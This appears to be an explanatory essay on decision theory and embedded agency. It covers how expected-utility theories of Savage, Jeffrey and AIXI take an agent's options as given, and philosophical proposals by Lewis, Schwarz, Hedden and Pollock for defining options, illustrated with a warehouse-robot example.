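# Which options an embedded agent can choose among

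## Expected utility, and agents that are part of their world

Decision theory, a field shared by philosophers, economists and statisticians, studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but possibly a firm or a machine. Under the field's best-known principle, the expected-utility rule, an agent should weight the value of each possible result of an option by how likely that result is, add up the weighted values, and choose the option with the highest total. The rule ranks a list of options but doesn't determine which options belong on the list. That is harder to settle when the agent is itself a physical part of the world it reasons about, with no clear line between the two. Philosophers work on this question, as do researchers in agent foundations, a field that tries to describe agents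 in exact mathematical terms.

An option is one of the alternatives an agent can choose among in a situation, and the option set contains all of them. A state is a way the world might be that affects the result but is outside the agent's control. An outcome is what follows when the agent takes a certain option in a certain state. A credence is the agent's degree of belief in something, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. *Decision Problems*, a book chapter on how to frame choices, adds the condition that the agent must be capable of performing each option and equally capable of forgoing it. By convention, the options also form a partition, which means that the agent takes exactly one of them in every possible course of events.

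With $P(s)$ for the agent's credence in state $s$, $o(a,s)$ for the outcome of option $a$ in that state, and $u$ for utility, the expected utility of an option is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s}P(s)\,u(o(a,s))$$

and the rule is to choose an option for which this number is highest.

For example, a warehouse robot might have to choose between lifting the crate in front of it and waiting. Its credence is 0.8 that the crate is sturdy and 0.2 that the crate is flimsy and would break if lifted. A safe lift has utility 10, a broken crate has utility −20, and waiting has utility 0 whether the crate is sturdy or flimsy.

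| | Sturdy crate (0.8) | Flimsy crate (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lifting comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4, so the robot should lift. If its credence that the crate is sturdy fell below two thirds, it should wait. The sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. If a broken crate were worth −60, the outcomes would keep the same ranking, but lifting would come to −4, so the robot should wait. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which option has the highest expected utility.

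Leonard Savage turned this picture into a full theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and economists still mostly use his version. He strictly separated states, which the agent has beliefs about, from outcomes, which it has desires for, and acts, which it chooses among. "Acts" is his word for options. An act is a function from states to outcomes. Lifting, for example, is the function that pairs "sturdy" with a moved crate and "flimsy" with a broken one. Savage derived credences and utilities from preferences. He proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey six axioms, then exactly one set of credences, together with a utility scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, represents the agent as following the expected-utility rule. The proof requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. Ten states and ten outcomes already yield ten billion acts, as Herrmann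 (2023) points out in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*. In the crate example, one of the functions leads to a broken crate whether the crate is sturdy or flimsy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that many such functions match nothing an agent could do even in principle.

Richard Jeffrey's framework, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), has a single kind of object, the proposition: something true or false, such as that it will rain, or that the robot lifts the crate. The agent has a credence in each proposition and also a desirability for it, which is the expected value of its being true. Acts are the propositions that the agent can make true at will. To find the desirability of a proposition $p$, divide it into a partition $p_1,\dots,p_n$ of the different ways in which it could be true, and take the average:

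$$Des(p)=\sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i\mid p)$$

For the robot, "I lift" splits into "I lift and the crate is sturdy" and "I lift and the crate is flimsy". The answer is again 4 if the robot's credence that the crate is sturdy doesn't depend on whether it lifts. But Jeffrey's formula uses credences conditional on the act, so its answer can differ from Savage's. Suppose the robot has noticed that it almost never lifts a flimsy crate, so its lifting would be good evidence that the crate is sturdy, and its credence in a sturdy crate given that it lifts is 0.95. Jeffrey's formula then gives 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, although lifting a crate doesn't strengthen it. Evidential decision theorists accept this kind of reasoning, while causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. As Herrmann stresses, Jeffrey's agent, unlike Savage's, can hold beliefs about its own acts. In both frameworks, someone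 still has to supply the list of acts open to the agent.

### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, where the person is clearly separate from the weather. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that most formal theories of rational action assume this kind of separation between agent and environment, and that no real agent has it. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but his mind is large enough to model every game it might be, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent dualistic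 if, like Alexei, it interacts with its environment only through fixed inputs and outputs.

The most exact model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI works in steps. At each step it sends out one action $a$ from a fixed set, and the environment sends back an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers all the computable ones. Each candidate is a program $q$ for a universal computer $U$; the program takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long receives the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every additional bit halves the weight and simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. At step $k$, with $m$ as the last step, AIXI picks

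$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a given sequence of observations and rewards in response to a given sequence of actions. The square bracket is the total reward still to come in that sequence. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over what the environment might send back, and the maxima reflect the assumption that AIXI will also pick the best action at every later step. This is the expected-utility rule again, with programs as the states and total reward as the utility.

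According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as more of a definition than an algorithm. That work also describes AIXI as "embedded in an arbitrary computable but unknown environment", but "embedded" here means only that AIXI exchanges signals with an environment. AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers, because those environments are all computable and AIXI is not.

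Hutter has since acknowledged the limitation himself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, and compare it to a person playing a video game. The environment can change which actions AIXI takes, through observations and rewards, but it can never overwrite the policy by which AIXI chooses them. AIXI cannot represent a falling crate as smashing its own processor. Its option set is also never in doubt, because at every step it is the set of actions the modeller wrote down.

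Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an embedded agent, who is inside the environment she is trying to improve. They list four features of such an agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. These features are related. Emmy can change herself because she has parts, and an environment much bigger than she is might contain copies of her, which would make it hard to tell which signals are hers. Herrmann, who brings the distinction into philosophical decision theory, describes an agent whose boundary may shift over time and between levels of description, or which may have no boundary at all. The world can affect such an agent other than through perception, and the agent can affect the world other than through its actions.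 His example is an agent that heats up as it thinks about what to do, and so warms its surroundings.

This complicates the most basic instruction in decision theory, "maximise $f(a)$ over the actions $a$". Following it requires a function $f$, which consists of a set of possible inputs and a value for each. Alexei has both, because his controller has a fixed set of buttons and the game's code determines what each would do, so he can treat the choice as a search through inputs. Emmy, in Demski and Garrabrant's phrase, "just has an environment, and this environment contains her". Her action is one more fact about that environment, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

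Suppose the warehouse robot had a perfect simulation of the whole warehouse, including itself. Running the simulation would produce one history, in which the robot's program issues one command. To get a table with a row for each option, someone would have to change the command in the simulation and see what follows. They could make the change at the wire to the motor, at the memory cell that stores the command, or in the program. Changing the signal on the wire varies the movement of one arm, while changing the program varies the behaviour of every machine that runs it. Nothing in the simulated physics identifies one of these places as the point where the robot chooses.

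Designers routinely give robots such functions. They list some commands and write a model of what each one does, and the robot searches the list. This works for most purposes, but $f$ then comes from the designers rather than from the robot's own physical situation, and it depends on their decision about where the robot stops and the warehouse starts.

More recent models include part of the agent in the world it reasons about. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, observe that the standard theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, treats agents as "decoupled" from their environment. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. Wyeth and Hutter study a simpler variant, joint AIXI, which learns a single probability distribution over the entire history of actions and percepts (observations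 and rewards together). It therefore has beliefs about its own behaviour, which the original AIXI lacks. But its makers still specify the actions it can choose from, and its history arrives already sorted into actions and percepts. Orseau and Ring make a far more radical proposal, in which the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this proposal captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory.

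### What the warehouse robot might choose

A few physical details make the robot a test case. The computer it runs on is inside its casing. Its designers listed three motor commands: lift, wait and reverse. Computing produces heat, so planning for a long time warms the casing. The robot's arm can reach its power switch, although no command on the list refers to it. A second robot in another aisle runs the same program.

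On the dualistic model, the robot has exactly three options, because the list has three entries. The other facts make that answer less certain. If the robot planned for another minute before moving, the casing would grow warmer without any motor command. Warming the casing may then be a fourth option, or it may be a side effect of deliberating, and it may matter whether the robot knows that computing makes heat. A lift command issued at the right spot would bring the arm up against the switch and cut the power to the computer that is choosing. The robot's body can do this, but whether the robot has the option of doing it may depend on whether its program can represent the switch, or on whether the robot knows where the right spot is.

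The second robot makes it unclear what the listed commands refer to. If both robots face the same kind of crate with the same sensor readings, both will issue the same command, so "lift" might mean the movement of one arm or of two. The list may also be too long. If the program and the sensor readings together determine that the command will be "wait", then the robot will not issue "lift" or "reverse" on this occasion, and it is not obvious in what sense it could have chosen them.

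## What the expected-utility rule leaves open about options

If the warehouse robot's list contains only lifting and waiting, the robot should lift, because lifting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 0. Now suppose the arm can also tilt the crate a few degrees, and a flimsy crate creaks when tilted. The robot could tilt first, lift if it hears nothing, and leave the crate alone if it hears a creak. Testing takes time, which lowers the utility by 1 in either state, so this plan yields 10 − 1 = 9 with a sturdy crate and 0 − 1 = −1 with a flimsy one.

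| | Sturdy crate (0.8) | Flimsy crate (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilt first | 9 | −1 | 7 |

The robot should now tilt, though only the list of options has changed. Its credence that the crate is sturdy is still 0.8, and it cares about moved crates, broken crates and lost time exactly as much as before. The new row also raises the confidence that the robot needs before it lifts straight away. If $p$ is its credence that the crate is sturdy, lifting is worth $30p-20$ and tilting is worth $10p-1$, so $p$ must exceed 0.95 for lifting to be the best option, up from two thirds without the third row.

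A list can also include acts the agent can't perform. A free scan that always told sturdy crates from flimsy ones would be worth 8, and if the designers wrote it into the table, it would have the highest expected utility even though the robot has no scanner. So, as Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice*, we can't predict what a rational agent will do from its credences and utilities unless we also know its options.

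Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, uses a kitchen example with the same structure. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The saucer does the same job as the tilt, but it has to be washed afterward. Savage then considers the objection that a spoiled omelet would force further decisions, such as what to eat instead. He replies that in that case the list of acts was inadequate, and "break into bowl" should be replaced with several longer acts, one ending with toast and another with breakfast at a restaurant. This repair works, but the person who sets up the problem has to notice that something is missing.

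Savage knew this process had to stop somewhere. Taken to the extreme, it would require a person to choose a single policy for the rest of their life, which he called "utterly ridiculous". People instead isolate what he called small worlds, problems narrow enough to analyse completely. He could not formulate criteria for selecting them, and thought the selection might be a matter of judgement and experience.

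### Savage's functions and Jeffrey's propositions

Savage's agent has to rank every function from states to outcomes, a requirement the economist and philosopher John Broome calls the Rectangular Field Assumption. The ranking doesn't determine which of these functions the agent can perform. In the tilting example, there are two states and five outcomes: the crate is moved at once, moved after a delay, left alone at once, left alone after a delay, or broken. The robot therefore has to rank 5² = 25 functions.

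Only three of the robot's 25 functions appear in the table. In the best of the 25, worth 10, the crate moves at once, intact, whether it is sturdy or flimsy. The robot can't bring this about, but the function's rank doesn't show that. Savage uses a separate symbol for the set of acts available in a given situation, and he proves that if this set is finite, it contains an act to which the agent prefers no other. The theorem takes the set as given. Herrmann therefore compares the ranking to a recipe that picks out the best act from those given as available.

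Savage needs the extra acts because he measures credences through preferences. To find out whether the robot thinks the crate is more likely to be sturdy than flimsy, he would check which of two bets it prefers. In the first, the crate moves safely if it is sturdy and breaks if it is flimsy. The second reverses these outcomes. A robot that prefers the first bet considers "sturdy" more likely. But the second bet contradicts what the robot believes about crates.

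Jeffrey objected to acts of this kind when criticizing an earlier theory by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and Herrmann shows that the objection applies equally to Savage's theory. Jeffrey imagines asking someone to rank a gamble that brings thermonuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. To take the gamble seriously, the person would have to believe that whoever offers it can make war and the weather depend on a coin toss. That belief would greatly change the person's credences about war and weather, which the question was meant to measure.

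Later theorists reduced the demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Bradley (2007) obtained a result similar to Savage's without the Rectangular Field Assumption, by adding structure to the things the agent ranks. Gaifman and Liu (2018) got essentially Savage's result while assuming only two distinct constant acts (a constant act has the same outcome in every state). These results make the ranking more plausible, but a modeller still has to say which of the ranked acts the agent can choose.

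Jeffrey's remedy was to drop the functions and have the agent rank propositions, which it can combine only with "not", "and" and "or". *Decision Problems* illustrates the difference with a traveller who thinks she can make it true that she arrives on time if traffic is light and late if it is heavy. She does not think she can make the reverse true. Savage's theory includes both as acts, whereas Jeffrey's does not require her to have any attitude to the second as an act.

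The change affects more than the length of the ranking. Suppose someone would rather receive a billion dollars in the mail than have fine weather next week. In Savage's theory, they must then prefer "war if heads, a billion dollars if tails" to "war if heads, fine weather if tails", provided that they don't think tails is impossible. Herrmann shows that the corresponding principle fails for Jeffrey. If $W$ (war) and $F$ (fine weather) cannot both be true, Jeffrey's averaging formula gives

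$$Des(W\vee F)=\frac{P(W)\,Des(W)+P(F)\,Des(F)}{P(W)+P(F)}$$

An agent might have a credence of 0.0001 in war, 0.5 in fine weather and one in a billion in getting a billion dollars, with desirabilities of −1000, 1 and 100 respectively. If the three are mutually exclusive, "war or fine weather" has a desirability of about 0.8, because fine weather is much more likely than war. "War or a billion dollars" has a desirability of nearly −1000, because war is much more likely than the money. Jeffrey's theory uses the agent's actual credence in each proposition, while Savage's functions can assign any outcome to any event.

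None of this identifies the agent's options. The proposition "I lift and the crate is sturdy" has a desirability of 10 for the robot, more than "I lift" or "I tilt first", but the robot cannot make it true just by choosing to. Jeffrey's definition of an act excludes it, because an act must be "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The theory has credences and desirabilities but nothing that represents this power. Skyrms (1990) notes that anyone applying the theory to a particular decision must pick out which propositions count as acts, and that this "requires causal judgment". Although Jeffrey wrote that deliberation is a matter "not only of clarifying your preferences, but of identifying your options", his formal theory covers only the preferences.

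### Richness and austerity

Herrmann turns these complaints into two requirements on any theory of an agent that regards itself as part of nature. Richness requires that the model contain all of the agent's reasoning, including its reasoning about itself, and that the agent have the same kinds of attitude towards itself as towards everything else. If it has credences about crates, it should also have credences about its own arm and its own choices. Austerity requires that the model contain nothing the agent considers impossible. Both requirements are relative to the agent's own view of the world, so its model may include angels unless the agent is certain there are none.

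Savage's theory fails on both counts. Its agent has no credences about its own acts, and the theory leaves out how the agent comes to believe that certain acts are available. That omission matters because finding a new option can change an agent's other beliefs. If the robot discovers that its arm can tilt crates, it may infer that the arm has a joint it didn't know about, and perhaps that the arm can reach the power switch. Herrmann uses an act like Jeffrey's to pose a dilemma. A model that leaves out the drastic rethinking the agent would need before it could take such an act seriously isn't rich enough, but a model that includes that rethinking contains possibilities the agent rejects, and so isn't austere.

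Jeffrey's theory does better. It is austere, and it treats "I lift" as an ordinary proposition in which the robot can have a credence. But it doesn't derive the robot's list of options from its beliefs. Herrmann calls such options exogenous, meaning they come from outside the model. In some applications a modeller lists them, and in others the agent supposedly identifies them in a way the model doesn't describe.

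Both requirements can be disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi denied that credences about one's own acts make sense, so he would not count their absence from Savage's theory as a fault. Austerity also has a drawback. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* acknowledges that a strong version rules out counterfactuals about events the agent is certain will not happen. The paper suggests that many apparent counterfactuals can be read as claims about the future. "You should have done B" might mean that B is the better choice next time a similar situation arises. That reading is plausible for a robot that lifts crates all day, but less so for a choice the agent will face only once. Richness is an ideal that no practical model could meet. Herrmann acknowledges this, and he assumes perfect reasoners with opinions about everything they can conceive of because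 he wants to separate the problem of being part of the world from the problem of limited computing power.

Herrmann also uses the requirements to interpret the field's history, which he describes as a series of steps in which theorists took something the modeller used to supply and derived it from the agent's attitudes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences among lotteries with stated probabilities. The robot, for instance, would be indifferent between waiting and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of a safe lift and a one-third chance of a broken crate. If a broken crate has a utility of 0 and a safe lift has a utility of 1, waiting therefore has a utility of two thirds. Savage derived the probabilities too, but he had to stipulate the vast collection of functions. Jeffrey replaced that collection with propositions that the agent itself takes seriously.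 In all of these theories the modeller still stipulates what the agent controls, and Herrmann proposes to derive control from the agent's credences and desirabilities.

This history is selective, as Herrmann acknowledges. The step from Savage's theory to Jeffrey's made the ranking more realistic but weakened the link between preferences and beliefs. In Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, several sets of credences can fit the same preferences unless desirability has no upper or lower limit, or the theorist adds assumptions about which propositions the agent considers more likely than others. But the gap that Herrmann identifies doesn't depend on his version of the history, because it exists in each of the three theories.

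### The rock that maximises expected utility

Researchers in agent foundations often raise the related complaint that knowing a system maximises expected utility doesn't help predict its behaviour. An observer can invent a suitable utility function for almost any system after watching what it does. For example, a rock on the warehouse floor maximises expected utility if its utility function gives the highest value to lying still, or to rolling whenever something pushes it.

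Requiring the observer to fix the option set first would partly answer this. The rock's set has one member, which is whatever the rock does. An only option is the best one under every utility function, so the rock's behaviour is no evidence for any of them. But this answer assumes that the rock cannot do anything else. An observer who added "float to the ceiling" to the rock's options could again describe it as choosing the floor. Ruling that out requires a reason why floating is not an option for the rock.

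For systems that do have alternatives, the option set makes a real difference. Suppose that an observer sees the warehouse robot lift on Monday, wait on Tuesday and tilt on Wednesday, each time with the same kind of crate and the same credences. On its own, this record fits a robot that is indifferent among the three, or one whose options varied from day to day. Now suppose the observer learns that the robot could only lift or wait on Monday, wait or tilt on Tuesday, and tilt or lift on Wednesday, and that it was never indifferent. Maximising expected utility would then require

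$$EU(\text{lift})>EU(\text{wait})>EU(\text{tilt})>EU(\text{lift})$$

which is impossible. Savage reports that when he finds a circle like this in his own preferences, he feels much as he does on finding that his beliefs contradict one another, and he reverses one of the preferences. Without the three option sets there would be no circle to find.

Even with the options fixed, an observer could describe the robot as maximising expected utility by supposing that it values a lift on Monday differently from a lift on Wednesday, or that it values only the exact three-day sequence it carried out. To test the description, the observer also needs to limit what the utilities can depend on, for instance by assuming that the robot always prefers more battery charge and otherwise cares only about the crates. If the robot then used charge to swap one crate for another, and used more to swap back, the observer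 could conclude that it was not maximising any utility function of that kind, at least if it had learned nothing between the swaps.

Economists face a version of this problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. Schwarz observes that most people have no stable disposition to say "yes" rather than "no", since they might say "yes" to a piece of cake and "no" to a saucer of mud. Economists therefore define preferences over something like Savage's functions instead of over the spoken words. But they observe someone saying "yes", so they first have to decide which function that "yes" stands for, which is the problem of options in Savage's terms. Schwarz thinks this step is far from trivial and that economists have largely ignored it.

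### Problems that come with their options

A decision theorist might reply that the theory doesn't have to explain where an agent's options come from. On this view, decision theory is the abstract study of decision problems, which by definition include a list of options. Schwarz grants that someone who understands the theory this way can perhaps ignore the question. *Decision Problems* takes a similar line. It starts from agents whose projects and surroundings already supply the problems they face. Where an agent can't identify its options or their consequences, the theory is "not false but inapplicable".

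The reply works well in several settings. Savage's theorems hold for any set of acts that meets their conditions, wherever the set came from. A person with an insurance offer can sign it or decline, and those two options are obvious without a theory of options. The robot's designers may want it to choose only among commands they have tested, and a stipulated list lets them ensure that. Leaving options out is also usually harmless. Schwarz mentions that a traveller at a fork in the road could sit down and try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. A table with rows only for "left" and "right" omits this option, but adding it would rarely change the result.

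It works less well when the theory has to connect an agent's beliefs and desires to what the agent does. Schwarz distinguishes three such uses: describing how people choose, prescribing how they ought to choose, and defining what it is to have certain beliefs and desires. A description without options yields no predictions, as the robot's third row showed. A prescription based on the wrong list of options can require a robot to use a scanner it doesn't have. The definitional use suffers too, because the same act can express different desires depending on what else the agent could have done. A robot that waits when it could lift something may have different desires from one that waits with a broken arm.

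The reply is harder to defend for embedded agents, because drawing up the list of options can be part of their decision. Suppose the warehouse robot isn't sure whether its arm can tilt crates, and finding out would lower its utility by 0.5. If it can tilt them, its best option is worth 7, and if it can't, its best option is worth 4. If its credence that it can is $q$, finding out is worth $7q+4(1-q)-0.5$. When $q$ is above one sixth, this is more than the 4 it would get by lifting now. A sensible robot ought to be able to make this ordinary expected-utility calculation, but the calculation requires a credence in the proposition "tilting is one of my options". A model whose options are exogenous doesn't specify when that proposition is true.

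## Being able to do something and knowing that one can

The obvious definition of an option, anything the agent can do, is ambiguous because "can" has several meanings, and even with the right one it leads to bad advice for agents that are unsure of their own abilities. Under this definition, tilting is one of the robot's options if its arm can tilt crates, whether or not its designers wrote a row for it. Scanning is not an option, because the robot has no scanner.

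### Three senses of "can"

Schwarz considers two senses of "can" irrelevant to decision theory. In the first sense, an agent can do something if the laws of physics and the past permit it. If the laws are deterministic, only one future is possible, so every agent would have only one option. In the second sense, "can" refers to skill. A pianist can play the piano even when there is no piano in the room, so playing it would count as an option even then.

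He isolates the sense that matters by comparing falling out of a helicopter with reaching a fork on a hike. Someone who falls will hit the ground whatever they believe or want, but which way a hiker turns depends on the hiker's beliefs and desires, and on how these combine into a decision.

Something can depend on an agent's psychology without being something the agent can do. Whether someone believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia depends on their psychological state, but nobody can adopt that belief by deciding to. Schwarz therefore requires that the agent's attitudes lead to the act through a decision. A decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about.

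Determinism doesn't remove options in this third sense. Suppose the warehouse robot has a credence of 0.6 that the crate is sturdy, and its program and sensor readings determine that it will wait. If its credence had been 0.8, the same program would have issued the lift command and the arm would have moved. This is true even if the laws of physics strictly fix what actually happens. By contrast, no change in beliefs and desires would make the rock on the warehouse floor float, because the rock has none. Schwarz points out that decision theory is widely used in artificial intelligence, where designers assume that a machine's architecture and inputs make its actions predictable.

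The definition is still vague about which variations are possible. For example, Schwarz leaves open whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation in the desires of someone with a severe fear of spiders.

### Lewis's definition and Bob's button

The philosopher David Lewis stated the idea more exactly in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He defined an agent's options as a partition of propositions, each of which the agent can make true at will. They are as specific as possible, so the agent cannot make true at will any proposition more specific than an option. If someone can choose between the front door and the back door, "I go out" is not specific enough to be an option, but "I go out by the front door" might be.

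A post on Schwarz's blog, *What are our options? (again)*, tests this on a man, Bob, who correctly suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch. Bob can therefore turn on the light by pressing it. Suppose that his credence in this is 0.7, and that he otherwise expects the button to set off an alarm. Light is worth 10 to him, an alarm −50, and leaving the button alone 0.

| | Light switch (0.7) | Alarm button (0.3) |
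|---|---|---|
| Bob presses | 10 | −50 |
| Bob doesn't press | 0 | 0 |

Pressing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = 7 − 15 = −8, so Bob should leave the button alone. But "Bob turns on the light by pressing the button" is worth 10, because if that proposition is true, the button isn't an alarm. If it counts as an option, Bob should press according to the expected-utility rule. His evidence is the same as before, but the result changes because the description of the act contains a fact that he doesn't know.

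Lewis's definition excludes this option. Turning on the light by pressing corresponds to the top left cell of the table. Since options form a partition, other options would have to cover the right-hand column, where the button is an alarm. Bob can't make any proposition in that column true, because the button is in fact a light switch.

This answers one objection to Lewis's definition but raises a worse one. "Bob presses" isn't an option either, since Bob can make something more specific true, namely that he presses and the button is a light switch. Bob therefore has no options at all on Lewis's definition.

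Schwarz's earlier post *What are our options?* shows that the problem is general. Anyone who can raise their hand can also make it true that they raise their hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This conjunction is more specific than "I raise my hand", so it replaces that proposition as an option. The same happens with every other fact outside the person's control. All of the person's options would then entail all of those facts, and none would cover the possibility that Caesar did not cross.

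Schwarz rejects the possible objection that nobody can make the conjunction true because nobody can now affect what Caesar did. "I raise my hand" is also equivalent to a conjunction, "I have a hand, and if I have a hand, I raise it." A person choosing whether to raise a hand doesn't make it true that they have one, so the objection would also rule out raising a hand.

He thinks the definition is flawed because it leaves out what the agent believes. If someone is certain that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, all their options can harmlessly entail it, because options only have to cover the possibilities that the agent takes seriously. But this is a problem when the person is unsure. In a quiz show where raising a hand means betting that Caesar crossed, the option "I raise my hand and Caesar crossed" guarantees a win.

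### Acts that might fail

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, uses the example of a hiker called Jane to raise the same difficulty. She comes to a creek and could ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. Fording it would be best because it avoids a detour, and she is in fact able to do it. But the water is fast and thigh-deep, and she seriously doubts that she would get across.

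If fording the creek is one of Jane's options, she ought to ford it. Hedden rejects this conclusion because Jane cannot know that she ought to, nobody would call her irrational for turning back, and nobody who knew her beliefs and desires would predict that she would ford it. The expected-utility calculation goes wrong because it weights each outcome by its probability given that the act is performed. Given that Jane fords the creek, the probability that she tries and fails is zero, so the calculation gives no weight to her being swept away, however terrible that would be.

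Restricting Jane's options to what she believes she can do would remove fording from her list. But if she wrongly believed that she could ford the creek, the theory would imply that she ought to do something impossible. Hedden next considers restricting her options to what she knows she can do. Suppose Jane has lost her doubts and knows that she can cross, while her double, Twin Jane, has the same beliefs and desires but faces a creek that she can't cross. Fording is then an option only for Jane, so the two women ought to do different things, although neither can tell which position she is in. Hedden concludes that an agent's options must depend only on its beliefs and desires, and then argues that these options are decisions.

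*Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) traces the appeal of the Twin Jane case to a wish that agents should never be mistaken about their own options, so that they know every option they have and never believe they have one they lack. Koon argues that this is impossible if options depend on abilities, because abilities depend on what is about to happen. Any agent might be a second away from being hit by a bus it hasn't seen. A good theory can make mistakes about options rare, but it can't eliminate them. This is hard to deny for an embedded agent, because its arm, power supply and processor can all fail between the decision and the act.

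Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, calls the underlying assumption "action omnipotence", meaning that the agent can infallibly perform whatever it chooses. Suppose someone offers you ten dollars to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or a hundred to wiggle your right one. The right finger is paralysed, and you don't know whether the paralysis will have worn off by then. If wiggling each finger is an option, you should choose the right one because the reward is larger, even if that finger will almost certainly still be paralysed. It is more sensible to compare attempts. If $p$ is the probability that an attempt with the right finger would succeed, trying it is worth $100p$ dollars, compared with ten for the left, so you should choose it only if $p$ is above 0.1.

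Practical decision analysts often make this substitution, and Pollock once thought it solved the problem. He changed his mind because agents can't always try. Suppose he throws a wooden block into an incinerator and then asks you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying. If he had only tricked you into thinking the block was burnt, you still couldn't try, although someone else could paint it. And if the block was gone but you believed it was in front of some paint sprayers, you could try by flipping their switch. So what an agent can try to do depends on its beliefs at the time of acting, and because there is always some delay between deciding and acting, the agent can't be sure of those beliefs in advance. Pollock concludes that no act is infallible, so restricting the expected-utility rule to infallible acts would leave no acts for it to rank.

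He keeps ordinary acts on the list and changes how to value them. For an act $A$, his measure is

$$U(A)=P(\text{can try }A)\,\bigl[EV(\text{try }A)-EV(\text{nil}\mid\text{can try }A)\bigr]$$

where $EV$ is expected value and "nil" means doing none of the alternatives. The subtraction matters. Imagine that you will get ten dollars whatever happens. Act $A$ would earn ten more, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Act $B$ would certainly earn one more. Simply multiplying the value of trying by the chance of being able to try gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for $A$ and 11 for $B$, which wrongly favours $B$. Pollock's formula gives 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 for $A$ and 1 × (11 − 10) = 1 for $B$.

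This is a reasonable way to value unreliable acts, and an agent that uses it doesn't need to be sure that it can do everything on its list. But Pollock deliberately takes the set of alternatives as given, so the robot can't use the formula to work out which acts to evaluate.

### Two ways to exclude what the agent doesn't know

The other approach is to keep the expected-utility rule and restrict the options. Schwarz proposes that no option may entail a fact that the agent is unsure of and can't control. The options are then the most specific propositions that meet this condition and that the agent can make true. "Bob turns on the light by pressing" would fail because it entails that the button is a light switch, while "Bob presses" seems to pass. A more popular restriction, which Schwarz attributes to Jeffrey and J. H. Sobel, is that the agent must be certain that it can make the option true.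 Bob isn't certain that he can turn on the light by pressing, so this restriction also excludes that option.

Both restrictions help an agent that is unsure whether its motors work. Suppose the warehouse robot is certain that a crate is sturdy, so raising it is worth 10. The robot has a credence of 0.9 that its lift motor works, and the motor does work. If the motor had seized, sending it a current would start a fire, worth −100.

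| Proposition | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| I raise the crate | 10 |
| I send the lift command | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 |
| I send no command | 0 |

The robot should send no command. Schwarz's restriction excludes "I raise the crate" because it entails that the motor works, which the robot doesn't know and can't control. The certainty requirement also excludes it, because the robot isn't certain that it can raise the crate.

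Now suppose that the motor has seized but the robot is certain that it works. The certainty requirement alone counts "I raise the crate" as an option, so the theory recommends something the robot can't do. Schwarz makes the same point about someone who falsely believes that they can fly. His restriction avoids this problem because it keeps Lewis's condition that the agent really can make the option true. Under this restriction, the robot's option is to send the command, and the theory correctly predicts that it will do so and start a fire.

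The certainty requirement also fails if the robot has two arms and knows that exactly one of them works, but not which. The robot is certain that one of its available commands would raise the crate, so "I raise the crate" meets the requirement, although the robot can only guess which command to send. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz describes someone who must choose between two berries, knowing that one is a blueberry and the other is poisonous, but not which is which. They can be certain that some available decision would lead to eating the blueberry, but it would be absurd to advise them to "eat the blueberry".

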